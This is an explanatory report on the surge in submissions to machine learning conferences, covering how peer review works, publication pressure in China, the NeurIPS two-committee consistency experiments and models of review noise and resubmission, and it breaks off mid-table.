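# Publication pressure and submission volume in machine learning: a question of sociology or of governance for AI safety?

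## How machine learning research is reviewed, and what the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data, including the large language models behind today's chatbots. Its researchers publish mainly at a few very large yearly conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs another, AAAI, which covers all of artificial intelligence. Before any of these conferences accepts a paper, other researchers read and score it, usually without pay, in a process called peer review. The number of papers submitted to NeurIPS each year has more than tripled since 2020.

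Some of those papers are safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or to measure whether they would. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Safety papers at the conferences face the same deadlines and overworked reviewers as other papers, so the growth in submissions could affect which safety results people believe and which safety researchers find jobs. People disagree about whether anyone can steer that growth, or whether it is a social process that they can explain but do little about.

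### Why the field publishes at conferences

In most sciences, a conference is mainly a place to meet. According to Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, researchers submit two-page abstracts, which are lightly reviewed, and send serious papers to journals. In machine learning and in computational linguistics, the neighbouring field Reiter was writing about, conferences review the full paper, and acceptance counts as publication.

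Machine learning also has journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accept submissions all year. Their papers are a small share of those presented at conferences. NeurIPS invited 88 journal papers to its 2026 meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions*, while its main track accepted 7,900 papers.

Speed is one reason for the arrangement. A conference has a fixed date, so its organisers must decide which papers to accept by a set deadline. NeurIPS set its 2026 deadline for full papers at 6 May and promised authors an answer on 24 September, twenty weeks later. Accepted authors also get an audience and, according to *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), recognition from the research community.

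Chen and colleagues think that speed, once an argument for conferences, now counts against them. The life cycle of a piece of AI research is now often under seven months, they write, so a yearly meeting presents results that are already out of date, and a paper that is rejected once may no longer seem new enough to be accepted the next time. Researchers get around the delay with preprints, which are papers they post publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. A preprint makes the result available at once, so the author still wants the conference mostly to judge the paper.

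### From submission to decision

To submit a paper to the main track of NeurIPS 2026, each author first needs a profile on OpenReview, the website where the conference runs its reviewing. There they declare their employers and conflicts of interest. Conflicts include any family tie, doctoral student-adviser link, or co-authorship of a research article in the last three years. In a small specialism, this can rule out a good share of the people who know the paper's subject best from reviewing it. The authors must also choose the right track, because they cannot switch later. A duplicate or irrelevant paper risks desk rejection, meaning rejection by the organisers without full review.

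Next, the conference assigns reviewers. Software on OpenReview matches them to papers, and they can bid for papers they would like to read. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the organisers relied less on bids that year because of collusion rings (groups who arrange to review one another's papers favourably) and fake reviewer accounts. They accepted that this probably sent some papers to less suitable reviewers. Many reviewers also have their own papers in the same cycle. Authors who must review as a condition of submitting are called reciprocal reviewers.

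About three reviewers then read the full paper, and each writes a report and gives a score. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that this takes about 184,000 hours for NeurIPS 2026, or 92 years of one researcher's working time. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a proper review takes two hours. At ICLR 2026, reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, nearly four for every valid submission.

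The authors read the reviews and reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, weighs all this and recommends a decision. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or one for about every 13 papers. Another 199 senior area chairs oversaw them, with more than a hundred papers each.

The program chairs, volunteer researchers who run a conference's selection in a given year and set its rules, make the final decisions. There are very few of them; ICLR (2026) lists four for its 2027 meeting. Because they cannot read thousands of papers, they look for those where the reviewers disagree with one another or with the area chair, and try to hold the whole conference to one standard.

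Conference chairs can overrule reviewers' scores. At NeurIPS in 2025, some area chairs won acceptance for papers that reviewers had doubted. Others found serious flaws after the rebuttal period had closed, and the program chairs rejected those papers despite their high scores. Some authors objected that they had no chance to answer the new criticism. The chairs replied that another round of responses for everyone would have added weeks to a schedule they could not change.

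The review for ICLR 2026 showed how much authority program chairs have. A malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The program chairs reset every score to what it was before the rebuttal, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. According to ICLR's retrospective, acceptances then tracked reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years.

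Researchers usually resubmit rejected papers. In 2026, NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September and ICLR closed its submissions of full papers on 25 September, so anyone who had registered an abstract with ICLR by 18 September could resubmit a rejected paper there the next day. The same paper may therefore be counted in the submission totals of two or three conferences, and adding those totals overstates the amount of research.

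### The growth in numbers

Submission volume is the number of papers sent to a venue in one cycle. Some organisers publish it. For other years, the most convenient record is the acceptance announcements of RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research institute (RIKEN AIP, 2024, 2025, 2026). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives the overall total for AAAI's 2026 meeting, and the source for ICLR 2027 is a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026).

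| Conference | Submissions | What the figure counts | Accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | Submissions | | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | Submissions | | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | Full papers | 25.8% | RIKEN AIP |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | Valid papers, main track | 5,290 (24.5%) | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | Valid papers, main track | 7,900 (25.7%) | Arbuzov and colleagues |
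| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | Submissions | 6,352 (26.6%) | RIKEN AIP |
| AAAI-26 | nearly 29,000 | Submissions to the conference | | Verma |
| AAAI-26, main technical track | 23,680 | Submissions to that track | 4,167 (17.6%) | RIKEN AIP |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | Valid papers, including those later withdrawn | 5,355 (27.4%) | ICLR |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | Unofficial figure | | Hiemstra |

RIKEN AIP attaches the AAAI figures in these rows to the 2025 meeting, but they fit 2026 much better, because Verma reports that AAAI-26 drew about twice as many papers as the year before, and half of 29,000 is far below 23,680. For ICML 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) gives "over 24,000", slightly more than RIKEN AIP's count.

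The ICLR 2027 figure is the least certain. Hiemstra wrote of 60,000 submissions on 8 October 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues, relying on a 13 October report in *Nature*, write that the total looks set to exceed that number. A figure of about 56,000 also circulates, but it seems to be the sum of all ICLR submissions from 2013 to 2026, because it comes from a table that accompanied the claim that 2027 had more submissions than all earlier years combined. It is also unclear whether the 60,000 are full papers or include abstracts that never became papers. If the figure is even roughly right, submissions to ICLR tripled in a single year.

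Estimates of growth in submissions depend on which papers are counted. The number of valid main-track papers at NeurIPS grew by 42% between 2025 and 2026. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, reports a doubling, from around 20,000 to around 40,000. The larger figure presumably includes other tracks, or papers that dropped out early.

Acceptance rates have the same problem. At ICLR 2026, the organisers desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions, and authors withdrew 5,042. The chairs decided on 13,763 papers and accepted 5,355, which is 27.4% of the valid submissions but 39% of the papers that received a decision. (The categories add up to 59 more than 19,525, which suggests that a few papers were counted in two of them.) ICLR's retrospective gives the 27.4% rate in a sentence that begins with the decisions, so readers could easily mistake it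 for the share of decided papers that were accepted. Authors often withdraw after bad first reviews, so the 27.4% rate is the better guide for someone about to submit. The 39% rate covers only papers that stayed in review until a decision.

As submissions have grown, NeurIPS has continued to accept about a quarter of them, so the number of accepted papers has grown too. The 2025 chairs say venue space played a negligible role in their decisions. But if a conference always accepts 25% of submissions, a thousand extra papers with no chance of acceptance create 250 more places for the others. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that fully automated research agents could be used to game acceptance this way.

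### What peer review is for

Whether growth on this scale does harm depends on what review should achieve. The program chairs of ICLR 2027 name four purposes. Review picks out the findings that deserve wide attention, since nobody can read everything. It improves the work, because authors prepare more carefully for a critical reader and reviewers point out faults. It signals credibility to outsiders who must act on research they cannot assess. And it helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power years before anyone can know a paper's impact.

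The chairs add that reviewers judge two separate things, correctness and significance. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, and significant if its finding is "new, unexpected, and important". The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though it can take enormous work to check, and significance as a matter of a community's taste.

Credibility with outsiders matters more to safety research than to most machine learning research. A regulator or company executive may have to rely on a test indicating that a model can't help with some dangerous task, and false reassurance could do real damage. These readers need the result to be correct above almost everything else, and the conference's notion of significance suits their needs less well. A reviewer who follows the criteria faithfully could mark down a careful replication confirming that an existing safety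 test works as its inventors said, because the finding is neither new nor unexpected.

Sorting papers and allocating jobs also matter to safety research, because they help determine which warnings other researchers notice and who can keep working on them. Improving individual papers has no special link to safety, and the improvements may come months after the preprint began circulating.

### Two questions about the same fact

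In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores during the discussion with authors, but then kept silent or remained critical in private exchanges with the area chair. The chairs concluded that these reviewers had raised their scores just to end the argument.

Why the reviewers gave way is a sociology question, to be answered by explaining researchers' behavior in terms of their incentives, norms and standing. The chairs' explanation is fatigue, because authors now press their case harder and at greater length. It may also matter that a reviewer gains little from holding firm, while the author may badly need the acceptance. Publication pressure would then explain both why authors persist and why reviewers give way, since admission, jobs, promotion and funding depend on how many papers researchers publish and how highly the venues rank.

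The governance question is what anyone could do about it, that is, who can set and enforce rules, by what means and with what effect. An answer would be a decision someone could make. For example, program chairs could shorten the discussion or tell area chairs to give little weight to unexplained late score changes.

The sociological and governance answers are both needed. If fatigue is the cause, a shorter discussion should help. If the cause is what universities and companies reward, program chairs can ease the symptom, but removing the cause is up to hiring committees. Even a good explanation may not give anyone a decision to make.

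### The positions, and a test for them

Writers on the surge in submissions disagree about who could usefully act on it. The NeurIPS chairs of 2025 mostly treat growth as something a conference adapts to by recruiting more people and putting more effort into calibration, and they are optimistic that standards have held. The ICLR chairs for 2027 believe a conference can ration submissions, and have capped how many papers an author may send. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that conferences should change how they judge papers rather than limit submissions, and Chen and colleagues would go further and separate reviewing from the yearly meeting. Another view is that, at least for safety, all of this is secondary, because companies and governments make the decisions that matter, such as whether to release a model, and need not wait for any conference.

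Arbuzov and colleagues propose a specific change to how papers are judged. An AI system would first return about a fifth of submissions as unready. Each remaining paper would have a short summary in a fixed format, and researchers who submitted other papers would rank these summaries in sets of ten. Only the top 30% of all submissions would receive three full reviews. In the proposers' simulation, this process takes 3.4 hours of expert time per submission, compared with six today, and selects better papers. But no one has measured how well researchers judge a paper from such a summary, and anyone whose paper is eliminated early would get no written review from a human.

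We can compare such different claims by asking who could decide, what rule they used, whether behaviour changed, and whether safety research changed. An institution with the authority to make rules counts as a lever here only if those rules measurably change what researchers do or which results people believe.

NeurIPS's 2025 attempt to discipline careless reviewers can serve as a test case. The program chairs had the power to decide, and their rule let them withhold reviews from authors who had not delivered their own reviews on time. It also required them to desk-reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers, and they desk-rejected 11 papers for that reason. It is harder to tell whether behaviour changed. Eleven cases among more than 20,000 reviewers could mean that the threat worked or that the chairs caught only the worst offenders, and there is no comparison group because the rule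 applied to every reviewer. The rule treated safety research like any other subject, and the chairs published no breakdown by topic that would show whether reviews of safety papers improved.

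## Where the pressure to publish comes from: admissions, hiring and venue rankings

Universities, employers and funders decide what an accepted paper is worth, because they, rather than conferences, control doctoral admissions, jobs and contract renewals. The case for a sociological reading of the surge in submissions starts with these incentives. As long as another paper improves someone's chances, people will keep writing them, and program chairs who change their rules will mostly be coping with the result.

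China is a good place to examine this argument, partly because it produces so many papers. Chinese researchers submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an account of the closing figures by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The reward for publishing is also unusually visible in China. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, grades conferences A, B or C, and universities use the grades in promotions and performance reviews.

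### How the reward reaches an undergraduate

Chinese students can enter graduate school without taking the national entrance exam if their own university recommends them, a route known as *baoyan*. The newspaper report *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (Hou, 2026) describes one student who took this route, whom it calls Cheng Zhenfei. Cheng stopped chasing his class ranking in his second year because he judged that grades alone would not get him out of a lower-tier university. He looked up which teachers had helped students publish at A-grade conferences and told one of those teachers that he wanted a first-author paper for his application. He said research was purely a means to an end for him.

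By the time he applied, Cheng had one A-grade paper accepted and two other papers under review. He sent more than 300 emails to possible supervisors in March, and from May to July he worked online for six research groups at once. This is one student's recollection, but Hou describes the same timetable as customary in computing, where students focus on grades in their first year, join a laboratory in their second and work on papers in their third.

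The professors who receive those emails have targets of their own. Universities require master's and doctoral students to publish papers before they graduate, and assess teachers when their contracts come up for renewal, according to NetEase's *从本科开始卷AI顶会论文？* (2026), an article from the magazine *The Intellectual*. In 2019, Tsinghua University's computing degree committee drew up a list of A and B venues to go with its requirements for students' research, and told students to aim for the A venues first (Tsinghua University, 2019). Pei and He (2025) describe a journalism lecturer whose contract required her to publish three papers in core journals in three years. Her field is far from machine learning, but the pressure works the same way.

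In the newspaper comment *创新谈丨让想做“慢科研”的人能慢下来*, Zhang (2026) calls papers "hard currency" for graduate places and internships, and argues that the pressure passes from professors down to undergraduates. Students also put pressure on professors. Some professors told *The Intellectual* that they could not slow their groups down even if they wanted to, because their students are in a hurry to publish.

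### The appeal for slow research

On 16 October 2026, Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published an appeal for students to do "slow research". Teachers and researchers, mostly in computer science and AI, signed it; NetEase's article puts their number at 120. They urged undergraduates not to do research just to raise their paper count. They also promised not to screen doctoral applicants by number of papers, and to look at how well applicants understand their research and how they think.

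Han had been interviewing applicants that September. One, at the start of his third year, had already submitted a first-author paper to ICLR but could not clearly explain what problem it addressed or what was new in it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the applicant had run the experiments and finished in two months. He said he was anxious because his classmates had submitted so many papers. Han also compared two students who had joined his group and found that the one with several papers was average, while the one with none did well. Two students are too few to support a general conclusion, and Han already believed what they seemed to confirm.

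Many people welcomed the appeal at first. Then students noticed professors on the list who had turned them down, and suspected that they set a high bar for papers. A common insult was that the signatories had boarded the bus and welded the door shut. Students also looked up how much the signatories published. The technology outlet Jiazi Guangnian identified 119 of the 120 and found that they were named on an average of 27 papers each in 2025, with a median of 21, though a professor with a large group is named on many papers that students wrote. By mid-November opinion had turned so far against the appeal that Han was no longer adding names, to protect his colleagues.

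Some critics wrote a counter-appeal for "fast research". They argued that students have to work fast as long as the rules reward speed, and that the signatories should change the rules to allow slower research instead of appealing for it. The signatories who spoke to *The Intellectual* largely accepted this diagnosis. They said they could not change graduation requirements or their own contracts, so they had promised the only thing they could.

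It is harder to establish whether professors select applicants by paper count than either side acknowledged. Every account of the best-known threshold, three A-grade papers for a doctoral place in Hong Kong, is hearsay. Xue Tianfan, a signatory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had already heard the same number about a top North American university when he was applying, and later learned that his supervisor had never used it as a threshold. Another student in Hou's report, Qin Li, got into Zhejiang University this year without a paper.

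But Qin also described a group that selected more than 200 students by résumé before interviewing anyone. Nobody can judge how deeply that many applicants think from a page each, but a list of papers is easy to read. So even if a professor sincerely ignores the number of papers when making the final choice, applicants without any may never get that far. This fits Cheng's experience, as interviewers asked him how complete his papers were and how much of the work he had done only once he was past the résumé stage.

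### Why no student can slow down alone

The students' reply to the appeal describes a collective-action problem, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. In an example with invented numbers, a hundred students compete for places, and each can submit one paper or two.

- Having one more paper than the others is worth 3 points to a student, and having one fewer costs 3.
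- Writing the second paper costs its author 1 point of effort.
- Every second paper takes reviewers' time from the rest, which costs each of the hundred students 0.04 points.

| | The other 99 submit one paper | The other 99 submit two |
|---|---|---|
| **A student submits one** | 0 | −6.96 |
| **A student submits two** | +1.96 | −5 |

Whatever the others do, a student gains 1.96 points by adding the second paper. So all hundred add it, nobody gets ahead, and each ends with −5 points when they could all have had 0. Four of the five lost points come from worse reviews. The example leaves out the extra papers' value to science, which would reduce the loss if they were good.

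Review quality is hard to measure, but conferences are clearly straining to find enough reviewers. Verma reports that AAAI tripled its program committee to 28,000 people for its 2026 meeting, so at least two thirds of them had not served on it the year before.

By the same numbers, a promise by 120 people might change little. If some professors stop counting papers and the rest carry on, the value of being ahead shrinks in proportion to the share of places controlled by those who stop. The second paper stops being worthwhile only when that value falls from 3 points to below 1.04, which would require professors controlling about two thirds of the places to stop counting. Until then, even a student who fully agrees with the appeal has reason to write the second paper, unless they plan to apply only to people who signed it.

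### More researchers, or cheaper papers

The number of papers could also have grown because the field has more people, without any pressure to publish. Chen and colleagues provide the best measurement of this. They used CSRankings, a public database of computer science publications, and divided the number of AI papers by the number of AI faculty, counting a professor who works in several areas as a fraction in each. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of AI faculty nearly doubled. Papers per faculty member also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year, over twice the rate in the rest of computer science. Together, these changes increased the number of papers roughly fourfold, and growth in faculty accounts for about half of that increase.

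Pressure does not explain all of the other half, because the calculation leaves students out of the denominator. A professor who supervises twice as many students can publish twice as much without anyone working faster. AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 different authors, but only a comparison with the previous year's author count could show whether there were more authors or each was busier. Chen and colleagues also classed 71% of 405 Reddit threads about conferences as negative. That is at best an impression of the mood, since contented people have less reason to start a thread.

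Growth in the number of students explains little of the rise in submissions over the last year or two. Chinese universities planned to admit 435,000 computing students in 2024, over 40,000 (about 10%) more than the year before, and those students are now in their third year, when they try to publish. But ICLR's submissions grew by 68% for its 2026 meeting. For 2027, NetEase's article reports more than 62,000 registered abstracts and over 40,000 valid papers, so the figure of 60,000 in circulation probably counts abstracts, and the true increase is closer to a doubling than a tripling.

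AI tools that help write papers fit the timing better. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the preprint site arXiv received 17,271 papers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total has risen more since ChatGPT than in the three decades before it. These counts cover every discipline on the site, not just machine learning. AI tools can't have started the growth at the conferences, which Chen and colleagues show was already steep before any program could draft a usable paper.

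AI tools that make papers easier to write and the pressure to publish are better seen as parts of one explanation for the growth in submissions. In the example above, suppose AI cuts the effort of a second paper from 1 point to 0.2. The gain from writing it rises to 2.76, and students would stop writing it only if professors controlling 92% of the places stopped counting it. The saved effort could instead have given students a shorter working week or more time on a single paper. Competition is probably why so much of it went into extra submissions.

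Xue points out an effect in the opposite direction. A few publications used to show that a student had reached a certain standard, whatever the merits of the individual papers. Now someone with a shaky grasp of a subject may be able to publish too, and Xue believes that professors and company recruiters have noticed. If he is right, the reward for publishing many papers will shrink without anyone appealing for restraint. His view of recruiters is an impression, however, and the ICLR figures suggest that students have not noticed any such change.

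### When a ranking or a funder changes the reward

If outside bodies set the reward for publishing, submissions should change when one of those bodies changes the reward. The China Computer Federation (CCF) seemed to provide a test in 2026, when it moved IJCAI from grade A to grade B. The federation can change grades on its own authority, and its academic committee rules even on small corrections to the list, such as the seven requests it considered for *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录部分期刊、会议更名通知* (2024), a notice about renamed venues.

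Leiphone concluded from the 4,000 Chinese submissions that the downgrade had not made researchers less keen on IJCAI, and that people may overestimate the influence of CCF grades. It also concluded that the lower grade had, to some extent, filtered out authors who only wanted an A. The dates weaken both conclusions, because most authors probably chose IJCAI while it was still an A. IJCAI closed its main track to full papers on 19 January 2026, and the copy of the new list on a personal website, NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition*, is dated March 2026. Some authors may have heard earlier, since Leiphone wrote in late August that the argument had lasted more than half a year. Leiphone also gives no Chinese total for any earlier year to compare with the 4,000, and IJCAI had begun charging for some extra papers in the same cycle.

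Leiphone explains the supposed loyalty by saying that researchers value IJCAI for subjects that other large conferences neglect, such as knowledge representation and planning. But IJCAI accepted far more papers on machine learning (164) and computer vision (125) than on knowledge representation (36) and planning (19), and researchers in the first two fields have plenty of A-grade alternatives. The August 2027 meeting in Kyoto will be a much better test of loyalty, because everyone who submits to it will know IJCAI's grade.

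The downgrade lowered the value of existing papers. *RegionCache* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), an image-generation paper from IJCAI 2026, must have been submitted before the March list came out, yet a Chinese university's website labels it "CCF B".

Funders can move even faster. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that would have barred papers from any institution under US sanctions. Within two days the CCF asked Chinese researchers not to submit to NeurIPS or review for it, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and apologised. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body that funds researchers, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for travel to the 2026 meeting.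 It also said applicants for its projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements.

Authors had almost six weeks to react before the NeurIPS deadline, and some researchers did stay away. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that some Chinese scientists refused invitations to help oversee the reviewing, and that the damage persisted after the apology. Total submissions still rose by 42%. Chinese submissions may have fallen while others grew faster, but only a breakdown by country would show whether they did. CAST is also just one funder, and it left a loophole by continuing to recognise papers that China's own societies had evaluated. Chinese doctoral students who needed an A-grade paper to graduate also still had to meet that requirement.

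### Who could change the reward

Since 2018, when Xi Jinping called on education officials to stop judging people by papers alone, the Chinese state has been trying to end the practice. A national plan with 22 reform tasks followed in 2020. Tsinghua issued its own guidelines in April 2019 (Yang, 2025), and four months later its computing committee approved the list of A and B venues. The list is compatible with the guidelines because it rewards quality over quantity, but a student who needs a paper at a listed venue is still under pressure to publish, and to do so at the venues that already get the most submissions.

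Changing one measure can also push competition onto another. Several universities, including Fudan, replaced fine-grained marks with broad grades so that students would stop competing over fractions of a point. Wu and Zhao (2026) found in *从卷绩点到卷活动，保研围城里的大学生* that high grades became common, so students turned to contests, social projects and papers to stand out. If admissions offices stopped counting papers, applicants would presumably compete on whatever was counted next. That might still reduce the workload of conference reviewers without helping students much.

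Safety researchers face the same incentives, because the CCF grades venues regardless of a paper's subject. The most likely effect is on which projects people choose. A student who needs a first-author paper in six months has little reason to spend a year checking whether someone else's test for a dangerous ability works. Han would rather ask applicants what puzzled them and how long they stayed with it, and a student could get more credit for that year under those questions. This is an inference from the incentives alone, and a supervisor who cares about safety can already make an exception.

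Supervisors have the most freedom here. Program chairs have no say over admissions, and a single professor can't rewrite a degree requirement or a CCF grade, but many professors choose their own doctoral students. One signatory told *The Intellectual* that if supervisors at the leading universities cared less about paper counts, students would gradually adjust. Students would first have to believe that supervisors cared less, and at present they can't see how supervisors choose. Each autumn the signatories could publish how many papers their new students had when they applied, so that applicants could check whether people without papers get in.

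## How much of acceptance is chance: the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS

Universities and employers reward accepted papers because they take acceptance as a sign of good work. NeurIPS has twice tested how reliable that sign is by sending the same papers to two separate committees and comparing their decisions. If acceptance depends heavily on which reviewers a paper gets, researchers have good reason to resubmit rejected papers unchanged, which would add to the number of submissions.

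### Two committees, the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, ran the first experiment, which they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review about a tenth of that year's submissions, also chosen at random. They assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors replied to both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

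The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people into two committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The reviewers did not know that a second copy of the paper existed. Submitting authors found out just before the first reviews arrived.

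| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
| Withdrawn after the first reviews | left out | 118 |
| Share of papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
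| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, mostly because both rejected them. Each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that accepted papers by lottery at a rate of 22.7%, the average in the 2021 experiment, would disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Real reviewing therefore produced about a third less disagreement than a lottery would.

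Many of the disagreements were close calls. The 2021 area chairs had marked which decisions could easily have gone the other way, and if these close calls count as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16% of papers. The program chairs later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. In 48% of the answers, the area chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

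The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Accepting more papers would not help much, because the committees' advantage over a lottery would stay about the same.

A possible flaw in the experiment is that, for 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. These one-sided replies cannot explain many of the 203 disagreements, since NeurIPS eventually accepted only two of the 50 papers.

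### Scores and later citations

By 2021 Cortes and Lawrence could also check whether the 2014 reviewers had recognised the papers that later became influential. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognising strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

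The correlation is near zero partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a relationship is harder to find when one of the two quantities varies little. In addition, citations measure influence, which a sound but unfashionable paper may never have. Even so, a hiring committee that compared two accepted papers by their review scores would learn almost nothing about which of them other researchers will use.

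Reviewers' confidence in their own judgment predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

### How noisy a single review is

We can use these results and a simple model to estimate review noise, the part of a reviewer's score that another reviewer of the same paper would not share. Suppose each score is the paper's quality plus the reviewer's error, and different reviewers' errors are unrelated. Let the variance, a measure of spread, be 1 for quality and *v* for the error in each review.

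1. When a committee averages three reviews, the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to *v*/3. The average score has a variance of 1 + *v*/3.
2. The averages of two committees have only the paper's quality in common, which contributes a variance of 1.
3. The correlation between the two averages is the shared variance divided by the total, or 1/(1 + *v*/3).
4. The correlation in 2014 was 0.55. So 1 + *v*/3 = 1/0.55 = 1.82, and *v* is about 2.45.

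The variance of a single reviewer's error is therefore about two and a half times the variance in paper quality. Two reviewers' scores would correlate at only 1/(1 + 2.45), or 0.29. Arbuzov and colleagues calibrated their simulation this way and found that a fresh set of reviewers would accept 50.5% of the accepted papers again, very close to what happened in both experiments. The estimate is rough, since *v* could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 within one standard error of the 2014 correlation.

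Cortes and Lawrence also compared scores for the same paper within a committee and estimated that half of the variation was subjective, which corresponds to a *v* of about 1. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but a *v* of 1 implies a correlation of 0.5 between two single reviews and 0.75 between averages of three. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points to a likely reason for such gaps. Reviewers see one another's opinions and move their scores closer together, so their final scores differ less than their original judgments did.

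More reviews per paper would raise the correlation, but slowly. With eight, it would be 1/(1 + 2.45/8), or about 0.77. At two hours a review, each paper would take 16 hours of reading rather than six, and the total for NeurIPS 2026 would rise from 184,000 hours to 491,000. The extra hours equal more than 150 years of one person's work. According to Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, the added reviews would raise the chance of acceptance from 74% to 90% for a paper that belongs just below the top 3% but within the top 10%.

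This calculation assumes that the eight reviewers judge independently. If one persuasive reviewer sways the others, the extra opinions are worth less.

It may take less effort to get better information than to get more reviews. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that going beyond three reviews rarely improved the outcome, while modest improvements in review quality often did. Authors can also provide information by ranking their own submissions. Using data from ICML 2023, *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one way of adjusting review scores to fit such rankings reduced the scores' mean squared error by about 21%. ICML is testing the idea in a randomised experiment at its 2026 conference. However, authors with more papers provide longer, more informative rankings, so the method could give people another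 reason to submit a lot.

### How rejected papers swell the total

Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta (2025), in *Queueing to publish in AI (and CS)*, calculate how much resubmitted papers can add to a conference's total submissions. They model a series of conferences that each get *N* new papers and accept a share *a* of all submissions, with every rejected paper resubmitted to the next conference.

If one conference receives *x* papers and accepts a fraction *a* of them, the next receives the (1 − *a*)*x* rejected papers plus *N* new ones. The number of submissions stops changing when *x* = (1 − *a*)*x* + *N*, or *x* = *N*/*a*. With 5,000 new papers each time and an acceptance rate of 25%, submissions settle at 20,000. If the conferences lower the rate to 20%, submissions settle at 25,000. In both cases each conference eventually accepts 5,000 papers, so the lower rate gives reviewers 5,000 more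 papers per conference without making the conference smaller.

Submissions take several conferences to adjust to a change in the number of new papers. If submissions have settled at 20,000 and the number of new papers doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, the next conference gets 25,000 submissions, the one after it gets 28,750, and the total gradually approaches 40,000. Some of the present growth could therefore be a delayed effect of papers written a year or two ago, and submissions could keep rising for a while even if the number of new papers stopped growing.

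Noise matters because it makes resubmission worthwhile, although it does not appear in the formula. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, even counting withdrawn papers as rejections. If reviewers always agreed, authors would know after one rejection that they should improve the paper or give up.

The least realistic assumption is that every rejected paper returns. If only a share *r* of them does, submissions settle at *N*/(1 − *r*(1 − *a*)). For 5,000 new papers, this gives:

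| Share of rejected papers that return | Submissions at 25% acceptance | Submissions at 20% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
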